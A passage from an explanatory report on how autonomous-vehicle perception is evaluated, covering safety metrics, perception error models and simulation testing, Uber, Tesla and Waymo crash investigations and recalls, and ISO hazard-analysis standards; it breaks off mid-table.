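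In one test scene, a car approached a junction while the detector missed a vehicle coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a standard average of precision and detection rate, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector found most of the other vehicles. Across 4,995 frames from 159 accident scenarios, F1 for object detection averaged 0.97 and the combined safety score averaged 0.55.

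Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical models of sensors instead of real detectors. They could adjust these models to produce dangerous misses, so the experiment confirms that the metric responds to such misses but does not measure how often real detectors make them. They also report that safety scores and ordinary scores rise and fall together in most scenarios. The factors of 16 and 4 are design choices, and a score of 0.55 does not translate into crashes per million miles.

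### The farthest reliable detection

Engineers can't compare a score between 0 and 1 with a stopping distance. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, a paper for the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, therefore proposed a measure in metres. For each image, they multiply the detector's confidence by the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes to get a quality value *y*. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the farthest distance *x* at which *y* is likely enough to be good:

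PCD = max{x : P(y > y₀) > p₀}

Engineers choose the thresholds *y₀* and *p₀*. Suppose that *y* at 60 metres averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.2. *y* then exceeds 0.5 about 60% of the time, so 60 metres qualifies if *p₀* is 0.5 but not if *p₀* is 0.9. Two detectors with the same average quality can therefore have different qualifying distances if one fluctuates more.

Jiang and colleagues recorded a red car and a pedestrian dummy at distances from 4 to 250 metres on a test road with artificial rain. In rain at night, the car's PCD (the range of reliable detection), averaged over many thresholds, was 37 metres with the detector GLIP and 22 metres with DyHead. DyHead had the higher average precision, 0.144 compared with 0.133, so choosing by that measure would have selected the detector with the shorter range. However, PCD broadly agreed with the usual measures in 11 of the 16 experiments.

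In clear daylight, the best of five general-purpose models that outline objects detected the pedestrian dummy at an average distance of 23.5 metres, barely more than the 23 metres the example car needs to stop. However, the models had no extra training for the test road.

PCD has two weaknesses as a safety measure. The formula takes the farthest qualifying distance even if detection is unreliable somewhere closer. The recordings also show only one dummy, so they cannot reveal whether the detector always misses some group of people. If such a group made up 1% of pedestrians, testers would need about 300 different people for a 95% chance of including at least one member.

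### Letting the errors reach the brakes

Tests on recordings are open-loop, meaning the software's decisions do not affect what happens next. In closed-loop testing, the software's output moves a simulated car, and the new position changes what the sensors receive. For example, a car that drifts sideways may get a worse view of a pedestrian.

*Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) tests driving models in the AlpaSim simulator. Each model runs once in each of 913 scenes, and scoring stops at the first collision or departure from the road. One run per scene is enough to compare models roughly but can easily miss a rare failure. By the rule of three, a model with no collisions in 913 runs could still crash in about one run in 300.

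Realistic camera and lidar data take a lot of computing to produce. A perception error model avoids the need for them by adding errors to the simulator's own list of objects. In Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, the idea takes this form:

perceived scene = true scene + error

response = driving policy(perceived scene)

The model has to reproduce both how often errors occur and how they develop over time. Piazzoni and colleagues use a Markov chain, in which the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the detector found it in the previous step. They fit separate chains for different distances, directions and degrees of obstruction, and add random errors in position.

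The 12-frame example shows how much the chain matters. Each row below keeps the overall detection rate at 90%:

| Chance that a miss continues into the next frame | Chance of missing all 12 frames |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1 in a trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 116 |
| 90% | 1 in 32 |

Piazzoni and colleagues learned their models from 1,000 recorded street scenes processed by Baidu's Apollo software. They then had Apollo drive 500 simulated runs for each combination of sensors and scenario, and counted the runs in which the car came within a metre of the obstacle:

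| Scenario | Front camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two did, but it put her in the wrong place, so the planning software did not predict that the car would hit her. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem. The scenario with both obstacles was safer than the one with the pedestrian alone because the car had already slowed down for the slow vehicle.

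These figures apply to Apollo's software of the time with another car's front camera, so they are poor evidence about camera-only cars in general. The error model also adds no false alarms. It was trained on labels recorded only twice a second, too rarely to show much about misses lasting a few frames. Its Markov chain treats all pedestrians in the same zone alike, so it can produce long misses by chance but can't simulate a person whom the detector never finds.

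Even an imperfect error model may be better than none. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) notes that studies of learned driving policies usually assume ideal perception. Researchers have built more flexible error models, such as the generative model in *EMPERROR* (2024), which they use to probe planning software.

### Searching for likely failures

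Most random simulation runs contain only uneventful driving. A search program can look for failures directly, but if it can choose any disturbance, it will find failures caused by disturbances that would never occur. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, therefore searched for the most probable disturbances that cause a failure.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. At each step, the program adds a disturbance to recorded lidar data and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward, which is more negative for less likely disturbances. The run ends when the perception system fails, and the program receives a large penalty if no failure occurs. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure earns the highest total reward.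 The program tries many sequences and spends more time on the promising ones.

In a small demonstration, the only possible disturbance was the loss of lidar points from one turning car, each with a probability of 10%. If *n* of *m* points disappear, the probability is

p = 0.1ⁿ × 0.9^(m−n)

so each additional lost point makes the event nine times less likely. The search found a failure that needed only 15 lost points in a single frame. The detector then reversed the car's heading by almost 180 degrees, and the prediction software expected it to drive the wrong way. An attack method that ignores probability removed 112 points.

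Delecki and colleagues then added simulated rain to 123 scenes recorded in clear weather. They defined a failure as losing track of a vehicle, misplacing it by more than two metres or badly mispredicting its path.

| Rain and type of failure | Scenes with a failure, random search | Scenes with a failure, learned search |
|---|---|---|
| 20–40 mm per hour, tracking or prediction | 25% | 51% |
| 5–15 mm per hour, tracking or prediction | 22% | 32% |
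| 5–15 mm per hour, prediction only | 22% | 29% |

In one scene, rain made a car pulling away from a traffic light appear to be turning into the test vehicle's lane, which could cause needless hard braking. The percentages describe how often the search succeeded, not how often perception fails in rain. Estimating that failure rate would require the combined probability of all the ways perception can fail. The scenes were replayed recordings, so no simulated car braked or crashed.

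*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), from another group, describes a newer method that uses closed-loop simulation. A language model turns initial highway and roundabout scenarios into test cases aimed at perception. Software then corrupts the positions and speeds that the simulated car receives. Each scenario runs once with the corruption and once without, so testers can tell whether the perception error caused the crash. The simulation is much simpler, though, with no sensor data and a car that follows fixed rules.

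### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from the driving instead of the errors. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the supplier Mobileye proposed it in 2017 as a set of mathematical rules that keep a car from causing a collision. One rule sets the minimum gap to the vehicle in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

The rear car travels at *v_r* and the front car at *v_f*. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time *ρ* and then brakes at *b* or more, while the front car may brake at up to *B*. If both travel at 50 km/h and ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 15 metres, and the rear car has to brake when it is smaller.

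The rule guarantees safety only if the perceived scene is correct. If the vehicle in front is stationary, the required gap is 27 metres. A car whose perception wrongly reports that vehicle as moving at 50 km/h could keep a gap of 15 metres, obey the rule and still hit it. Engineers can add a margin for errors in distance and speed, but a margin doesn't help if a pedestrian is missing from the list of objects, because the software calculates no gap for her.

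Some researchers have also used RSS to decide which detection errors matter. According to Topan and colleagues, this approach treats another vehicle as safety-critical if it and the automated vehicle would collide even when both brake to a stop. It does not account for a vehicle that swerves instead of braking. Gamerdinger and colleagues found that rating objects this way works poorly in dangerous situations, which is one reason EPSM uses other measures.

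### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

Despite the 12-frame example, average precision can predict collisions well. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, installed 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car and let each drive 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. They then correlated each detector's scores with its number of collisions:

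| Measure | Correlation with collisions (sign ignored) |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with nearby objects weighted more | 0.96 |
| nuScenes Detection Score, which adds errors in position, size, heading and speed | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path caused by perception errors | 0.77 |

Weighting by distance helped, as would be expected if most collisions involve objects close to the car. The measure based on the planned path did worse than plain average precision, although it seems more relevant to safety. Researchers therefore need to show that more elaborate safety metrics predict crashes better than simple ones. The experiments described here did not include such a test of EPSM or *Perception Characteristics Distance*.

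The correlations probably overstate how well average precision would work for choosing between good detectors. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and at the end, so they differed widely in quality. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the scores from the same drives in which they counted the collisions, and used only one planner. Each detector's drives covered 54 kilometres, so common errors dominate both the scores and the collision counts. A detector that always missed a certain 1% of pedestrians might do almost as well on both as one that didn't.

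For planners, the choice of open-loop score matters more. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight end-to-end models. A combined score like the one Fu and colleagues used on degraded images had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving scores. The correlation was only 0.45 for the score's collision component and 0.83 for its progress component.

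The eight models' open-loop collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, which leaves little room for a correlation. The results therefore do not show that avoiding collisions in open-loop tests hardly matters. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, so the model with the best collision score ranked only fifth on it. *iPad* (2025) found that collision measures correlated negatively with closed-loop results across 20 saved versions of one planner, and suggests that this is because other road users in its replayed scenes do not react to the car.

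All these comparisons use simulated driving. Checking a metric against real crashes is much harder, because even Waymo's record contains too few pedestrian injury crashes to establish which perception score would have predicted them. Engineers can collect more data on fleet indicators such as hard braking, but this data is useful only if those indicators are related to crashes.

### Does the simulator make the right errors?

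If a simulator's images are easier than real ones, a car may pass a test that it would fail on the road. Unrealistic artefacts in the images can also lead engineers to spend months fixing failures that would never happen. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% reported some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor realism together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. As with synthetic weather, more realistic images do not establish that a car will pass and fail the same tests in simulation as on the road.

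Perception error models need the same check. Piazzoni and colleagues consider a model valid only if the car behaves comparably with the model and with its real perception system. For a model learned from real data, testing this requires physical driving. Comparing the size and distribution of modelled and real errors is easier, but they regard it as less effective.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matching tests in simulation and with a small real vehicle on indoor tracks. They also tried two intermediate set-ups. In one, the real vehicle moved while its software received fully simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual obstacles into the vehicle's real camera and depth data.

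Differences in perception changed the vehicle's behaviour more than differences in how it steered and accelerated. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests and reproduced failures that the other set-ups did not. It also lets testers put a virtual pedestrian in front of a real vehicle without endangering anyone. But the tracks were indoors and the vehicle's depth sensor reached only five metres, so the experiment did not test whether a simulator can reproduce the errors that rain or low sun causes at 40 metres.

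## Crash investigations and recalls

Crash investigations draw on events on public roads, so their evidence doesn't depend on how realistic a simulator is. Investigators can often use the car's logs to work out what the software detected, when it detected it, and how it then drove. Because they take up cases in which something went wrong, these cases are good evidence of how perception fails but poor evidence of how often it does.

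"Perception failure" can mean several different mistakes. The car may not sense a pedestrian at the kerb because glare hides her from the camera, or it may sense her but misclassify her as a signpost. It may also detect and label her correctly but choose a bad path or speed. A driver-assistance system may also fail to warn its driver that its view has become too poor to rely on. The remedies differ, since new planning software cannot recover an image lost to glare, and a car that detects a hazard and drives on needs more than a better camera.

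### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental ADS killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then some 110 metres from her, travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The example car in the previous section could stop from the same speed in less than half that distance.

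The software labelled the woman at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it was slow to detect that she was walking into the car's path.

Uber's system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking so that false alarms would not cause needless hard stops. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Better sensors would hardly have helped, because the sensors had detected Herzberg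 in time but the software misclassified her.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver is supposed to catch its mistakes. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into how the system performs in reduced visibility, after reports of four crashes. NHTSA closed the first phase on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed second phase (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The upgrade expanded the investigation from an estimated 2.41 million vehicles to about 3.2 million.

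NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, fog and dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

The alleged defect is the missing warning rather than the missed vehicle, because the system is classed as driver assistance. NHTSA can accept that such a system will sometimes miss a vehicle, provided that the driver knows when to take over. In these crashes the driver may not have known, and the two failures probably had the same cause. Tesla's cars use only cameras, so glare that hides a vehicle also degrades the images the software uses to detect the glare. The warning is therefore a poor backup for the detector unless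 the software can detect glare more reliably than it detects vehicles in glare.

NHTSA has not published how many seconds of warning the drivers got, but a short warning helps little at high speed. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h alerts its driver two seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, the car still hits the vehicle at about 84 km/h.

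### Tesla's update and the three crashes

Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection function for the remaining cameras. A fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began developing an update to the function the day after filing that report.

Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" could mean that the driver would have been warned earlier but still crashed. The update would apparently not have changed the other six crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

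The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many concern the measurements needed to judge a degradation detector. NHTSA asked how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction to the view after it first appears, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver. It also asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The agency excludes conditions that the car can clear for itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on.

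NHTSA also asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of Tesla's visibility check, along with the thresholds used. It asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards, as raising a threshold would.

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. A milder alert is defensible if most alerts are false, as they tend to be for any rare hazard. But a driver who is watching the road, as Tesla requires, can easily overlook a silent yellow message on a screen, and a driver who isn't is even less likely to notice it.

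NHTSA also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but the title alone is weak evidence. The nine crashes also cannot settle the dispute over camera-only cars, because NHTSA has no matching count for similar cars with radar or lidar.

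### Tesla's position

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results and whether the capability would have helped in each of the crashes. Even if this more precise reading of the sensor works as Tesla described, it should help less with fog and dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

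Tesla also relies on the driver's duty to supervise. A footnote on its website says that FSD (Supervised) needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. In its letter, NHTSA cites that footnote alongside 15 public statements and asks whether each matches what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk answered a post about trouble with fog, rain and direct sun by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". When a user asked about texting while using the system, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

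These statements weaken the argument about supervision, because a driver who believes them has less reason to watch for fog and so depends more on a warning, which came late or not at all in the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, with the possibility of an extension. In its July letter, NHTSA still described the defect as alleged. For every relevant update, it also asked Tesla whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds.

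### Five Waymo recalls

Waymo's cars have no driver to warn, and its recalls mostly concern cars that detected something and then behaved wrongly. In a recall, the manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and must remedy it. Waymo usually does this by sending new software to cars it owns. Waymo writes the defect reports, so the explanations below are the company's own.

| Subject | Notified | Vehicles | Waymo's account of the failure | Remedy |
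|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Car yielded to the bus, then judged that it was in the way and drove on | New software, November 2025 |
| Flood water | May 2026 | 3,791 | Car detected the water and slowed but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development in May |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | New software, June 2026 |
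| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Car entered a closed lane and kept driving | In development; freeway driving suspended |
| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Car followed an officer's directions, then lost sight of the officer | New software, completed 6 November 2026 |

The number of vehicles recalled is a poor measure of a defect's severity. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a single incident can lead to a recall of almost the whole fleet.

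### Slowing down for flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed. Entering such water can make a car lose control.

This looks like a clear case of a correct detection followed by a bad choice. Slowing down is a sensible response to many uncertain hazards, but it does not make deep water safe to drive into. The word "potentially" in Waymo's account leaves some doubt about this diagnosis. Cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface of water, so the software may have recognised the flood but underestimated its depth. If so, perception also failed, because it found the hazard but measured it wrongly. Waymo's report does not give the software's estimate of the depth.

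As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules on the day of the incident to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, in effect narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). This protects the cars only where Waymo foresees the flood. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

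### Construction zones on freeways

The June recall followed 13 events described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction.

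Waymo attributed the Phoenix events to failures of recognition. For the Bay Area, it told NHTSA that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. A car that mistakes a line of cones for stray objects needs better perception, whereas one that recognises the closure but treats it as the lesser danger, perhaps because a truck is braking ahead, needs different priorities. Waymo's new software addresses both faults and also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which would limit the damage from either fault.

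NHTSA's official summary, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describes only the behaviour, in which a car may enter a closed zone and continue at speed, and does not mention this uncertainty.

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. One might expect such clustering from cars that share the same software, but Waymo does not say how many sites were involved.

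Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

### Closed lanes again

In November Waymo recalled its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling their driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

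The published event counts are not enough to tell whether the June fix worked. There were 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts depend on how much the cars drove on freeways, which Waymo has not published for either period. It had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its fleet had grown by the autumn. The rate per freeway mile could have fallen a good deal or not at all.

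It is also unclear whether the defect was the same. The California regulator described "recurring incursions", which suggests one persistent problem, but Waymo attributed the new recall to unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Workers can close a lane with any combination of cones, signs, barriers and parked trucks, so a car could handle the layouts from the spring and still fail on new ones. The distinction matters to engineers because a repeated failure would cast doubt on the earlier repair, whereas a new one would require them to account for a wider range of lane closures.

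One incident involved a rolling roadblock rather than cones. Highway patrol officers sometimes clear a stretch of freeway by weaving a police car slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, so that traffic stays behind it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, describes how a Waymo car caught behind such a roadblock tried to drive past it. Rivers adds that the car went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The car may well have detected the police vehicle perfectly, but it did not interpret the weaving as a signal to stay behind.

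### An officer out of sight

The hand-signal recall came after a collision. The car had been following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

At the critical moment, the sensors could not detect the officer, so the car needed to have stored the officer's instruction. Tracking software already stores the probable position of a hidden pedestrian, and some production cars store a traffic sign after it is out of view. An instruction is harder to store because the car has to keep obeying a raised hand while a bus passes in front of the officer, but not wait indefinitely if the officer has walked away. Hogan raises related questions, such as what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A test on single images could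 not reveal this defect, because the car might correctly identify everything visible in each image.

Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it notified NHTSA of the recall.

### How the school-bus defect arose

American drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after one of the company's cars drove around a stopped bus. In its opening document, NHTSA recorded that the car passed close to children getting off. It judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, partly because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

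Waymo traced the defect to an August 2025 software release. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. It had caused no such problem until the release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus might drive on to get out of the way if its software determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

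The car had therefore detected and identified the bus but wrongly predicted what it would do next, and an old rule turned that error into a dangerous action. A detection score would not have revealed the problem, and the prediction software might even have scored better on average after the change. To find the problem, engineers had to test the new predictions together with the old rule at a stopped school bus.

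Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September and identified the cause in October. It sent a fix to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, outside the normal release schedule. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That is some reassurance, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child can step out from behind the bus, where the car's sensors may not have a clear view. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes a letter from Austin's school district about a car that drove past "while the student was still in the road".

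### Incidents after the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked the company to stop driving near schools during pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure its cars would obey the law.

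On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo responded that it has made "significant improvements" and has "received no citations since March" (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

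The incidents show that the cars went on passing buses illegally after the update. They do not show that the update did nothing, because the period after it was much longer. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September 2025, when the faulty release was in wide use, and 17 November. By the end of June 2026 it had driven roughly another 135 million. The effect on the rate depends on how the incidents divide between those two periods, as these invented splits of 100 incidents show:

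| Before the fix | After the fix | Change in incidents per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | Down 80% |
| 20 | 80 | Down 47% |
| 10 | 90 | Up 20% |

All three rows fit NHTSA's statement that a majority came after the fix. The actual split would narrow the possibilities, but Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA has marked the total counts as confidential. Miles are also a crude measure here, because cars meet no stopped school buses at night or during the holidays.

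Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a citation requires someone to record the incident and then issue a penalty. The first known case, in September 2025, led to no citation. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March. Still, going from at least 12 citations in about seven weeks to none would be a real change, and would fit the company's statement that it has improved the software further since the original fix.

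### Why a fix might not last

Koopman has speculated that end-to-end training could make bad habits hard to remove, though he writes that the question is still open. He argues that this training produces sophisticated driving with less initial engineering effort, but gives engineers no obvious place to make a repair, so they have to guess which new examples will change the behaviour. More footage of stopped buses might teach a car to stop for buses that resemble those in the footage but change little in other situations.

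Waymo's account of the original defect does not fit the idea especially well. Its engineers found a specific conflict between two parts of the system and changed which one took priority. This conventional repair suggests that they could inspect at least some of what the software was doing. But the account covers only the behaviour that Waymo had found by November 2025, and the later failures may have been harder to trace.

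At least one of those later failures, in Austin on 12 January 2026, involved a wrong answer from the remote assistant, which retraining the driving model would not have prevented. The NTSB is investigating that incident and another two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and has not yet determined the probable cause of either. If the remaining incidents have many separate causes, the problem looks more like a long tail of edge cases than a behavior that retraining fails to correct.

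Waymo could test these explanations by replaying the recorded incidents in simulation with the software versions from before the fix, just after it and now. If the current version still fails for the original reason, the fix did not hold. If it passes the old cases but keeps failing in new ones, the fix worked but was too narrow. Outsiders cannot run this test without the recordings, but NHTSA can demand the results, and its query is meant to establish what caused the incidents after the fix.

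### What the files leave out

An incident can enter an investigation file only if someone notices it. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, so a violation there is more likely to leave evidence than in a city without them. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six, but this does not necessarily mean that the cars behaved worse in Austin. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine Tesla crashes through mandatory crash reports or the media. These sources will rarely include a car that loses sight of the road in fog for three seconds and hits nothing.

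NHTSA's recall form has a field for describing the cause of a defect, but it is blank in the public versions of Waymo's school-bus, flooding and construction-zone reports. Waymo explains the school-bus defect in detail elsewhere on the form and gives two possible explanations for the construction-zone defect. It describes only what the car did in the flooding case.

None of the files gives the number of encounters that the cars handled correctly, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Suppose that Waymo's cars illegally passed 25 stopped school buses. That would be one failure in 1,000 encounters if they had met 25,000 stopped buses, or one in 10,000 if they had met 250,000. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company's report includes neither that rate nor the rate for its own cars. Similar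 information is missing for driving in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage of its cars in each driving mode, from which the agency could calculate a crash rate per mile with FSD engaged. To measure the risk from glare, it would also need to know how many of those miles the cars drove in glare, and a car can only record that if it detects the glare.

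## Hazard analysis beyond broken parts

The published files on these cases contain little about broken parts. Uber's sensors were working on the night its car killed Elaine Herzberg, and Waymo's cars drove past school buses because their software ran as programmed. Hazard analysis means listing, ideally before release, how a vehicle could hurt someone and what will prevent it. Car engineers have long done this for parts that fail, and newer standards extend it to parts that work as designed but not well enough.

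### How ISO 26262 grades a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, such as a chip that fails at random or a programming mistake that every car shares. Engineers imagine the malfunction in a particular driving situation and give it three grades. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set them out as follows:

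- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and expresses how likely the situation is.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

If none of the grades is zero, their sum determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development work must be. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total gives QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality processes are enough.

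If a robotaxi's front camera stops sending images in town, the car could kill a pedestrian (S3). Town driving is common (E4), and nobody on board can take over (C3). These scores add up to 10, which gives level D. In a car with an attentive driver who could easily brake (C1), the same fault is level B.

### Why a dazzled camera falls outside it

When the sun shines straight into a working camera, many pixels reach their maximum brightness value, which is the correct reading for the light they received. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and deals only with faults that make the car deviate from it. Sun glare is not such a fault, because the camera is still working as its designers specified.

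A detector that fails in glare could be said to have a systematic fault, since every copy has the same weakness. ISO accepts this reading but says that such weaknesses need different measures from the usual protections against faults. For example, a second, identical camera helps if the first one's chip fails, but not in glare, because the sun affects both cameras.

ISO assigns other causes of harm to other standards:

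| What goes wrong | Main standard |
|---|---|
| The camera's image chip fails | ISO 26262 |
| The sun dazzles a working camera | ISO 21448 |
| A driver thinks the assistance is on when it is off | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker exploits a security hole in the car | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| A lidar beam injures someone's eye | Product standards such as IEC 60825 |

A stop sign with adversarial stickers is hard to classify under this scheme. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, but someone can put up the stickers without breaking into the car's computers. Abrecht and colleagues treat such a patch as a condition that exposes a weakness in the network, much like glare. That seems sensible for finding the weakness, but the frequency of attacks can't be estimated the way the frequency of glare can.

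### Four areas and a loop

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in the specification or in technical performance. Uber's software had a weak specification because it did not account for pedestrians away from crossings. A sensor with too short a range has a performance weakness.

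A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, emergency braking software on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The weakness is inaccurate classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to them |
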